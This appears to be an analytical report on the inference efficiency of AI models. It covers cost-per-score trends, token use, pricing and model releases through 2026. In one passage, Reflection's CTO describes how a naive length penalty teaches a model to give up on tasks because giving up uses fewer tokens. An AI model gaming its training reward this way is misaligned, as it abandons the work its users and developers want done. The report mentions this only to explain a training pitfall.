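In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) examined the cost of reaching both a fixed score and the best score. They calculated each model's cost on a test by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price available at the time. They recovered old prices from archived web pages, covering April 2024 to November 2025. The tests were GPQA Diamond, a mock version of AIME, and SWE-bench Verified (software repair).

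For models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was also about 5-fold, but its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data don't rule out a rise in cost.

To separate technical progress from competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which leave little room for a large profit margin because anyone can host them. For these models, the yearly fall in price was about 4.6-fold on both GPQA Diamond and AIME. Chips get about 30% cheaper each year for the same performance, and after removing that effect, a factor of about 3 remains for all other technical improvements. Shorter traces account for an unknown part of that factor, which also includes better training data and networks that activate fewer parameters.

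Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Setting a new record took larger models and longer reasoning, even as matching the previous year's best score became cheaper.

Gundlach and colleagues then asked how much of the improvement in scores went along with higher spending. They fitted two equations to the same models:

logit(score) = a + b × time

logit(score) = a + b′ × time + c × log(cost of running the test)

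Here logit(score) is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, ln(score / (1 − score)), which keeps the fitted scores between 0 and 100%. The first slope, b, is the observed trend in scores, and the second, b′, is the trend with cost held constant. If b′ is much smaller than b, much of the improvement coincided with higher spending.

They did this for several groups of models. The "best value" group contains models that no earlier model beat on both score and cost, and the "record" group contains only those with the highest score to date.

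| Test | Group | Data points | Yearly trend, b | Trend at constant cost, b′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Best value | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| GPQA Diamond | Record | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best value | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Record | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| AIME | Best value | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| AIME | Record | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 |

For the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant cuts the trend by 48%. A score of 50% would rise to about 79% in a year if cost could vary, but to 66% if cost were held constant. This reduction is the basis for the paper's finding that higher spending accompanied roughly half of the progress on that test. On the other two tests, holding cost constant cuts the trend by 19% and 15%.

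The result didn't appear among the record-setting models, although *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* and others have quoted it as a finding about the frontier. Controlling for cost left the trend unchanged for the seven record-setters on GPQA Diamond and made it steeper on AIME. But with only five to seven models, whose costs generally rose over time, a regression can hardly separate the effect of time from the effect of cost, so we can't tell from these data what share of progress at the frontier came from higher spending.

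Gundlach and colleagues also state the result by comparing the record-setters' observed trend (1.00) with the best-value trend at constant cost (0.68). By their figures, the observed trend is 48% faster, so the constant-cost trend is about a third slower.

A simpler check, limited to models that cost less than a fixed amount to run, gives a similar result. Scores on GPQA Diamond levelled off, but scores on AIME kept rising quickly. After about three months, a model that cost $0.10 for the whole test did as well as a $1 model had before.

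### Longer traces within one generation

Higher cost can come from a larger model as well as from more tokens. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to isolate the effect of tokens by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point. The two models probably share the same pre-training.

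He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, and they rose in a nearly straight line. He then extended the line down to the number of tokens that Sonnet 3.5 used. The gap between the line at that point and Sonnet 3.5's actual score is the improvement from training at equal length, and the rest of the improvement came from writing more tokens.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
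|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI researchers had earlier run the reasoning model with its thinking turned off and estimated that about half of the gain came from training and half from thinking. But even with thinking off, the model wrote about twice as much as Sonnet 3.5, so part of the gain they credited to training came from longer output.

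The 28-point gain on the hardest MATH problems took up to 30 times as many tokens, which works out to about 19 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, halving the tokens needed to reach a given score would add almost 6 points at a fixed token budget.

Ord's shares and those of Gundlach and colleagues can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Ord credits 92% of the gain on AIME to more tokens, whereas in Gundlach and colleagues' data 85% of the AIME trend remains at constant cost. Gundlach and colleagues hold spending constant, and the price per token was generally falling, so models could write more for the same money. Their "progress at constant cost" therefore includes improvements that developers got by using cheaper tokens for longer traces. The reinvestment view predicts this, although here the saving came from lower prices and not from shorter reasoning.

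The result covers one pair of models from one company, and it depends on Ord's guess about the starting point. Later reasoning models may have improved in a different way.

### Open problems at $300 and above

The FrontierMath Erdős test measures what one leading model could do on unsolved problems with a known budget. The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 conjectures, all posed or popularised by Paul Erdős and open as of August 2026. To solve one, a model has to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language that lets a program check proofs. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

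Of the five models tested, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any, and it solved two. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and changes to the agent's set-up. Across all attempts it solved five, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
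| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Spending more still found solutions, but at a higher cost per solved problem. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or $44,000 per solved problem. Most of the remaining problems had two to five attempts each, and none of those 172 attempts succeeded.

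A pricing mistake produced a cleaner comparison within the main run. Astra's prices weren't public yet, so Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, metered its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half as high. Attempts that were supposed to stop at $300 therefore ran to between $545 and $572. Astra disproved the first problem in that run for $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom later removed it from the official score. The same model with the same set-up thus solved two problems within $300 and three within about $550. The comparison isn't perfect, because the agent's budget display still showed money left after it had spent $300, which may have changed how it paced itself.

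If every successful attempt had cost half as much, a user with $300 per problem could have solved four problems instead of two. The cheaper solution to problem 1 would have cost about $203 and the solution to problem 548 about $182. Problem 571 would have cost $309, just over the limit. A user willing to pay $1,000 per attempt would mainly have gained a lower bill or the chance to make more attempts.

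Two solutions each came from only one attempt in three, so luck matters too, and cheaper attempts allow more tries. But halving the reasoning trace would cut the cost by less than half, because the agent also uses tokens to reread its history and write the proof in Lean. Formal proofs can be very long. An OpenAI model resolved an earlier Erdős problem in 18 pages, and a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

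By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 unsolved problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. These results don't show what Astra could have done with a larger budget, because the other solvers used different systems and weren't bound by the $300 limit.

### Why released models can't isolate token efficiency

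As noted earlier, all these comparisons are hard to interpret because a new model's size, training and tools usually change together. When GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score with far fewer tokens, it may have left out needless checks, used a shorter method, or done more computation per token. A technique for trimming traces would only leave out the needless checks. Using a shorter method would reflect better mathematical ability, and doing more computation per token might not reduce the total computation at all.

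Forecasts depend on knowing how much each improvement contributed to a gain. Suppose a new model scores 10 points more than the old one at the same cost. If 8 points came from better training data and 2 from shorter traces, a published method for shortening traces would add 2 points, not 10. No one can infer that split from the two models' scores and costs alone.

Ord ran into this problem when he wanted to extend his comparison to later generations of reasoning models. The developers could compare two versions of a model that differ only in the amount of reinforcement learning. Outsiders have only the released models, where improvements from every other source would look like gains from reinforcement learning. The additional Erdős attempts have a milder form of this problem, because Epoch AI changed the agent's set-up along with the budget.

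Even changing only one part of training doesn't isolate the effect of shorter outputs. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* compares pairs of small image-and-text models that DatologyAI trained identically except for the data. At 4 billion parameters, the model trained on curated data used 2.3 times less compute per correct answer and was 14 points more accurate. Its outputs were shorter by a factor of roughly 1.9, and the remaining factor of about 1.3 came from getting more answers right. When DatologyAI compared answers of equal length across all the model sizes, the curated models were still about 18 points more accurate. The curated data therefore made outputs shorter and also improved accuracy in a way that shorter outputs can't explain.

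## Market and release data: what happens to the savings

Shorter traces make a deployed model more capable only if someone uses the savings for harder work. Toby Ord argues that most users also need such savings before they can use more compute. To put 100 times as much test-time compute into each query without losing money, a developer would have to charge users 100 times as much per query, and Ord doubts that many would pay it. He expects developers to use ten times as much compute per query only after better algorithms and cheaper chips have cut the cost per unit of compute to a tenth.

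### What users will pay for a task

Unlike reasoning costs, training costs can be spread over more customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer spends an extra $1 billion on training and users make 10 billion queries. The training adds 10 cents to the cost of each query, or 1 cent if use grows tenfold. An extra 10 cents of reasoning per query stays at 10 cents however many people use the model.

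If a user will pay W for a task and a unit of compute costs u, the task gets W/u units. In the notation of the theory section, its score is P(eW/u), where e is the efficiency factor. With the same model and W, the score can rise only if u falls or e rises. In AISI's FrontierMath runs, ten times as many tokens added 11.7 points on average, so a tenfold fall in unit cost would give a user with a fixed budget roughly the same gain.

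The argument's weak point is its assumption that W stays the same. Ord's critics expect users to pay more as agents take on longer tasks, since a person would also charge more for them. The argument holds better for tasks with a fixed value, such as answering a customer's question about a refund. A correct answer is worth the same to the company whether the model wrote 500 tokens or 50,000.

None of this limits the records set in laboratories, because somebody has to pay for a record only once, as Epoch AI did when it spent over $220,000 on attempts at the Erdős problems. Efficiency therefore matters more for what customers can routinely use than for the highest score a model can reach.

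### Where the extra tokens went

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, processed 25 times as many paid tokens in September 2026 as a year earlier, and twice as many as a month earlier. These figures come from a chart by an OpenRouter engineer. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) describes the growth as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of a resource in total when they can use it more efficiently.

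Total use can grow because there are more users, because each user runs more tasks, or because each task takes more tokens. Only the last could make the system better at a given task. These invented cases all produce the same total:

| | Users | Tasks per user | Tokens per task | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More customers | ×25 | ×1 | ×1 | ×25 |
| More delegation | ×5 | ×5 | ×1 | ×25 |
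| More compute per task | ×5 | ×1 | ×5 | ×25 |

No public data split OpenRouter's growth this way. Du and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from 2025 that reasoning models' answers to benchmark questions were getting about five times longer each year. If that rate had continued and applied to paid use, longer answers would account for a factor of 5, leaving another factor of 5 for users and tasks. But customers choose their own models and effort settings, so benchmark answers may be a poor guide to what they buy.

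Much of the growth seems to have been in cheap work, judging by the models customers chose. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost about $0.05 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, led OpenRouter's monthly ranking with almost 12 trillion tokens. GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $0.09 per task and had 11.4 trillion. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.43 per task at high effort and had 1.8 trillion. Tom's Hardware puts Claude Fable 5 in the low billions, but that figure covers only output tokens. Many customers also buy directly from Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenRouter's ranking doesn't count that use.

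The difference between output and total tokens is large for agents. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* measured both on coding tasks with Kimi K3, and *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports this breakdown at low effort:

| | Share of tokens | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 6.6% | 19.6% |
| Stored input, read again | 89.9% | 26.8% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% |

At maximum effort, output made up 2.5% of the tokens but 50% of the cost. A total token count for agents therefore mostly measures how much context they reread. If customers switched from chat to agents, the total could rise many times over without any increase in reasoning per step.

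By the same figures, halving all the output would cut the bill by about a quarter. Halving only the reasoning would save less, because reasoning is only part of the output. Output is still a larger share of the cost here than in the DeepSWE runs above, where input made up 69% to 91%.

Developers haven't used efficiency gains to cut their total spending on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. These totals combine training with serving customers, so they don't show whether each task gets more compute.

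Epoch AI also estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the arithmetic capacity of the chips grew 2.6-fold. The two differ because running agents also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. If token use across the whole industry had grown 25-fold, each token would have had to use about a fifth as much of the capacity for running agents, unless many chips had been idle before. Smaller models and more rereading of stored input could both contribute to that reduction. But OpenRouter handles only part of the market and probably grew faster than the whole.

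### Cheaper tokens and dearer tasks

A fall in the price per token doesn't always lower what the user pays. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on nine sets of tasks and compared every pair on each set. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (22%), the model with the lower listed price cost more to run. In a revised version (2026) covering 12 sets of tasks, the share was 32%.

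Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a listed price 78% below that of GPT-5.2, but running it on all nine sets cost $643, compared with $527 for GPT-5.2. It used about 209 million reasoning tokens, while GPT-5.2 used about 34 million. On one AIME problem that both models solved in a similar way, Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749 reasoning tokens and GPT-5.2 used 461.

To test whether reasoning caused the reversals, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill without charging for reasoning tokens. The average number of reversals per set of tasks fell from 6.1 to 1.8, so reasoning length accounts for most of them. A buyer who looks only at token prices may therefore pass over the model that is cheaper to use. More buyers seem to be considering token prices. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) cites a survey in which 23% of respondents named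 cost per million tokens as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure in September 2026, up from 11% in August.

It is harder to tell whether completed tasks have become cheaper over time. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index that holds model quality constant, using posted prices and a capability scale estimated from benchmark scores. The quality-adjusted price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but the data don't show whether the price per completed task rose or fell. One version of the per-task index rises 36% a year, with a 95% interval from a 46% fall to a more than fourfold increase, while another falls 38% a year.

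The August version of Zhu's paper reported a result per task, but the November version withdraws it. The main problem is the token counts, which Artificial Analysis measured once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu applied to every earlier month. The index also covers only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls roughly 13-fold a year, so it can't contradict that estimate.

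Zhu's result per token suggests that sellers pass on their gains by offering better models at about the same price. The average posted price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year, and the prices of existing models barely moved. The entire fall in quality-adjusted prices came from new models that were more capable than the ones they replaced but cost about the same per token. Customers who kept paying the usual price got a better model, which is closer to the performance effect than to the access effect. But the index doesn't show how much of the improvement came from token efficiency, and it stopped falling in the first seven months of 2026.

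### Grok 4.6, Inkling Small and Beam

Three developers promoted new models in 2026 partly on how few tokens or turns the models needed. The table gives the available figures for each. The scores are from the Artificial Analysis index, which has changed between versions, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Model | Token use | Score | Cost per task | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 53 turns on AA-Briefcase, against 103 for Claude Opus 5 | 61 | $0.84 | One point behind the leader |
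| Inkling Small | 24,000 output tokens per task | 40 | – | Far behind the leaders |
| Beam | – | – | No price at release | Behind the top Chinese open models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |

Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, came closest to the best models. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, reports that it did about as well as Claude Opus 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks, while using about 500 million tokens to Opus 5's 2 billion. These figures are more plausible as totals for the whole test, though Xataka calls them averages.

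Grok 4.6 nevertheless cost more per task than its predecessor, Grok 4.5, although SpaceXAI hadn't raised its basic token prices. It therefore probably used more tokens per task than Grok 4.5 while using fewer than its rivals, which fits the reinvestment view. SpaceXAI also charges double for requests with more than 200,000 input tokens, which could explain some of the increase. But the efficiency advantage didn't give Grok 4.6 the lead, and in September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 matched its score of 61 for $0.55 per task.

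Inkling Small is a clearer case of existing abilities becoming cheaper. On the same index, DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 45,000 output tokens per task and GPT-5.4 mini 78,000, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*. Inkling Small beat the larger Inkling by 2 points on each of two tests of expert knowledge and reasoning, but did worse on agent tasks and factual knowledge. It saves money for users who need a model at this level, but it doesn't give the best results available.

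Training a model to keep its outputs short may take a lot of reinforcement learning. The American company Reflection AI trained its model Beam with a penalty for unnecessary tokens. Reflection's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that if a team applies the penalty naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task", because giving up takes fewer tokens. He said Reflection avoided this by doing a very large amount of reinforcement learning, after which the model could solve tasks and stay brief.

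Reflection ran more than 100 million rollouts over four weeks on a cluster of 10,500 chips. That is up to 7 million GPU-hours, or about four minutes of one chip's time per rollout. The company hasn't said how much of that compute it needed to make Beam concise, or whether shorter rollouts saved compute during the run. Antonoglou says making Beam concise had no downside. To check this, Reflection would have to train a second model the same way but without the penalty, and compare the two on hard tasks.

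### GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol

OpenAI's leading models have improved while using less time or fewer output tokens. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, again promising better results with fewer output tokens. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra scored 6.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal test of long professional tasks, with 22% fewer output tokens.

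Independent figures from Artificial Analysis also show progress, as Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports:

| Model | Index score (version 5.0.1) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | $4.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | $1.01 |

The new Astra scored about 5 points higher and cost 36% less per task. Much of that saving may have come from lower prices. OpenAI reduced the price of new input and output by 20% and the price of stored input by 60%. If stored input had made up 40% of the old bill, the new prices alone would have cut the cost by 36%. In the Kimi K3 coding runs, stored input was 27% to 38% of the bill. At those shares, the new prices would have cut the cost by 31% to 35%, and shorter outputs would account for little of the reduction.

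Lower prices can't explain the whole drop in cost, however. OpenAI says that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than the old one at less than a third of the cost. Price cuts alone would have lowered the cost only to 40% of what it was, even if every token had been stored input, so the new model must have used fewer tokens on that test. That may be partly because OpenAI chose a different effort setting.

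OpenAI also reports that the new Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on that test, at about 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI ran Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting and Astra below its maximum. The comparison also excludes nine of Fable 5.2's tasks because another model completed them in its place. On the broader index, the much more expensive Fable 5.2 still has the highest score.

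Some users think OpenAI cut reasoning too far. In the blog post *OpenAI may be in cost control mode*, micjm (2026) says the release "was widely panned" and calls the new models "underthinking outliers". micjm runs Agent Duel, a site where two models do the same real task and developers vote for the better result. Relative to their opponents in these contests, both new models wrote significantly fewer reasoning tokens than their predecessors did (p = 0.0064 for Astra and 0.00013 for Sol).

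The claim about length is plausible, since OpenAI also says that the new models write less. But micjm measures reasoning relative to opponents, and that ratio would also fall if the newer opponents reasoned more. The claim that quality suffered has no independent confirmation. Artificial Analysis scored the new Astra higher than the old one, and Epoch AI ranks it among the top two models on its own capabilities index. Epoch AI also tried both top models on real tasks from its staff, and neither met the standard it expects of an employee, but that doesn't show whether the new Astra is worse than the old one. Benchmarks can also miss faults that developers notice in daily work. Running GPT-6.2 Astra at several effort settings on the same Agent Duel tasks would show whether more reasoning wins it more votes.

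Sol gives clearer evidence of what happened to the savings. It matches the old Astra's score for about a sixth of the cost, an access effect that took less than three months. OpenAI tells subscribers they can get more done within their usage limits, so it expects many of them to use the savings for more tasks. Subscribers could instead run the same number of tasks at a higher effort setting, but OpenAI hasn't published how many do.

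### Does capability cause efficiency?

Releases like these are weak evidence that shortening a trace improves a model, because a better model may write shorter traces simply by finding the right approach sooner. Du and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen3 family were more accurate than smaller ones and used fewer tokens on the same problems. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 72% with about 20,200 tokens on average, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% with 36,200.

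Part of this pattern arises because failed attempts are often long. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens when it succeeds and 60,000 when it fails. If its accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, its average falls from 35,000 tokens to 22,500, even though its successful attempts are no shorter.

Something similar affects the two Gemini models. Gemini 3 Flash ran to its limit of roughly 64,000 tokens on about 50 of the 200 problems, and Gemini 3 Pro on about five. Without those, Flash averages about 27,000 tokens and Pro about 19,000, which halves the gap. The remaining gap may also be larger than it would be on ordinary problems, because Du and colleagues chose problems on which models differed most in length.

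As noted for GPT-5.2, a larger model that writes less doesn't necessarily use less compute. Du and colleagues applied a length penalty to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which then scored 15.5% with 23,671 tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model in the same family got the same score with 12,895 tokens, just over half as many, but by the rule of thumb from the first section it did about 2.5 times as much arithmetic.

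Comparing models of the same size before and after training is a better test of whether capability causes efficiency. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several 1.5-billion-parameter models, including DeepScaleR and the model it was trained from. On AIME 2024, with three attempts per problem, DeepScaleR solved 58%, against 46% for the original, and used 8,473 tokens per attempt instead of 14,195. Its training rewarded correct answers and had no length penalty, so the shorter traces seem partly due to better reasoning. The limits on rollout length during training probably contributed too. On easier arithmetic problems, DeepScaleR was more accurate than the original but wrote more than twice as much.

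Shim and colleagues' own method adds a bonus for correct answers that shrinks as the answer gets longer, but more slowly on hard problems. It brought the original model to 56% with 10,236 tokens, no better than DeepScaleR on either measure. When they applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter model, its answers became shorter on MATH-500 but longer on AIME. A more capable model therefore doesn't always write less, especially when it can use extra reasoning on a hard problem.

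Efficiency can also improve with hardly any gain in capability. The length penalty that Du and colleagues applied cut the 7-billion-parameter model's output by 43% and raised its accuracy by 1 point, or two problems out of 200. GPT-6.2 Astra's 22% reduction in output on GDPval v2 could have come from a similar penalty, better reasoning, or both.
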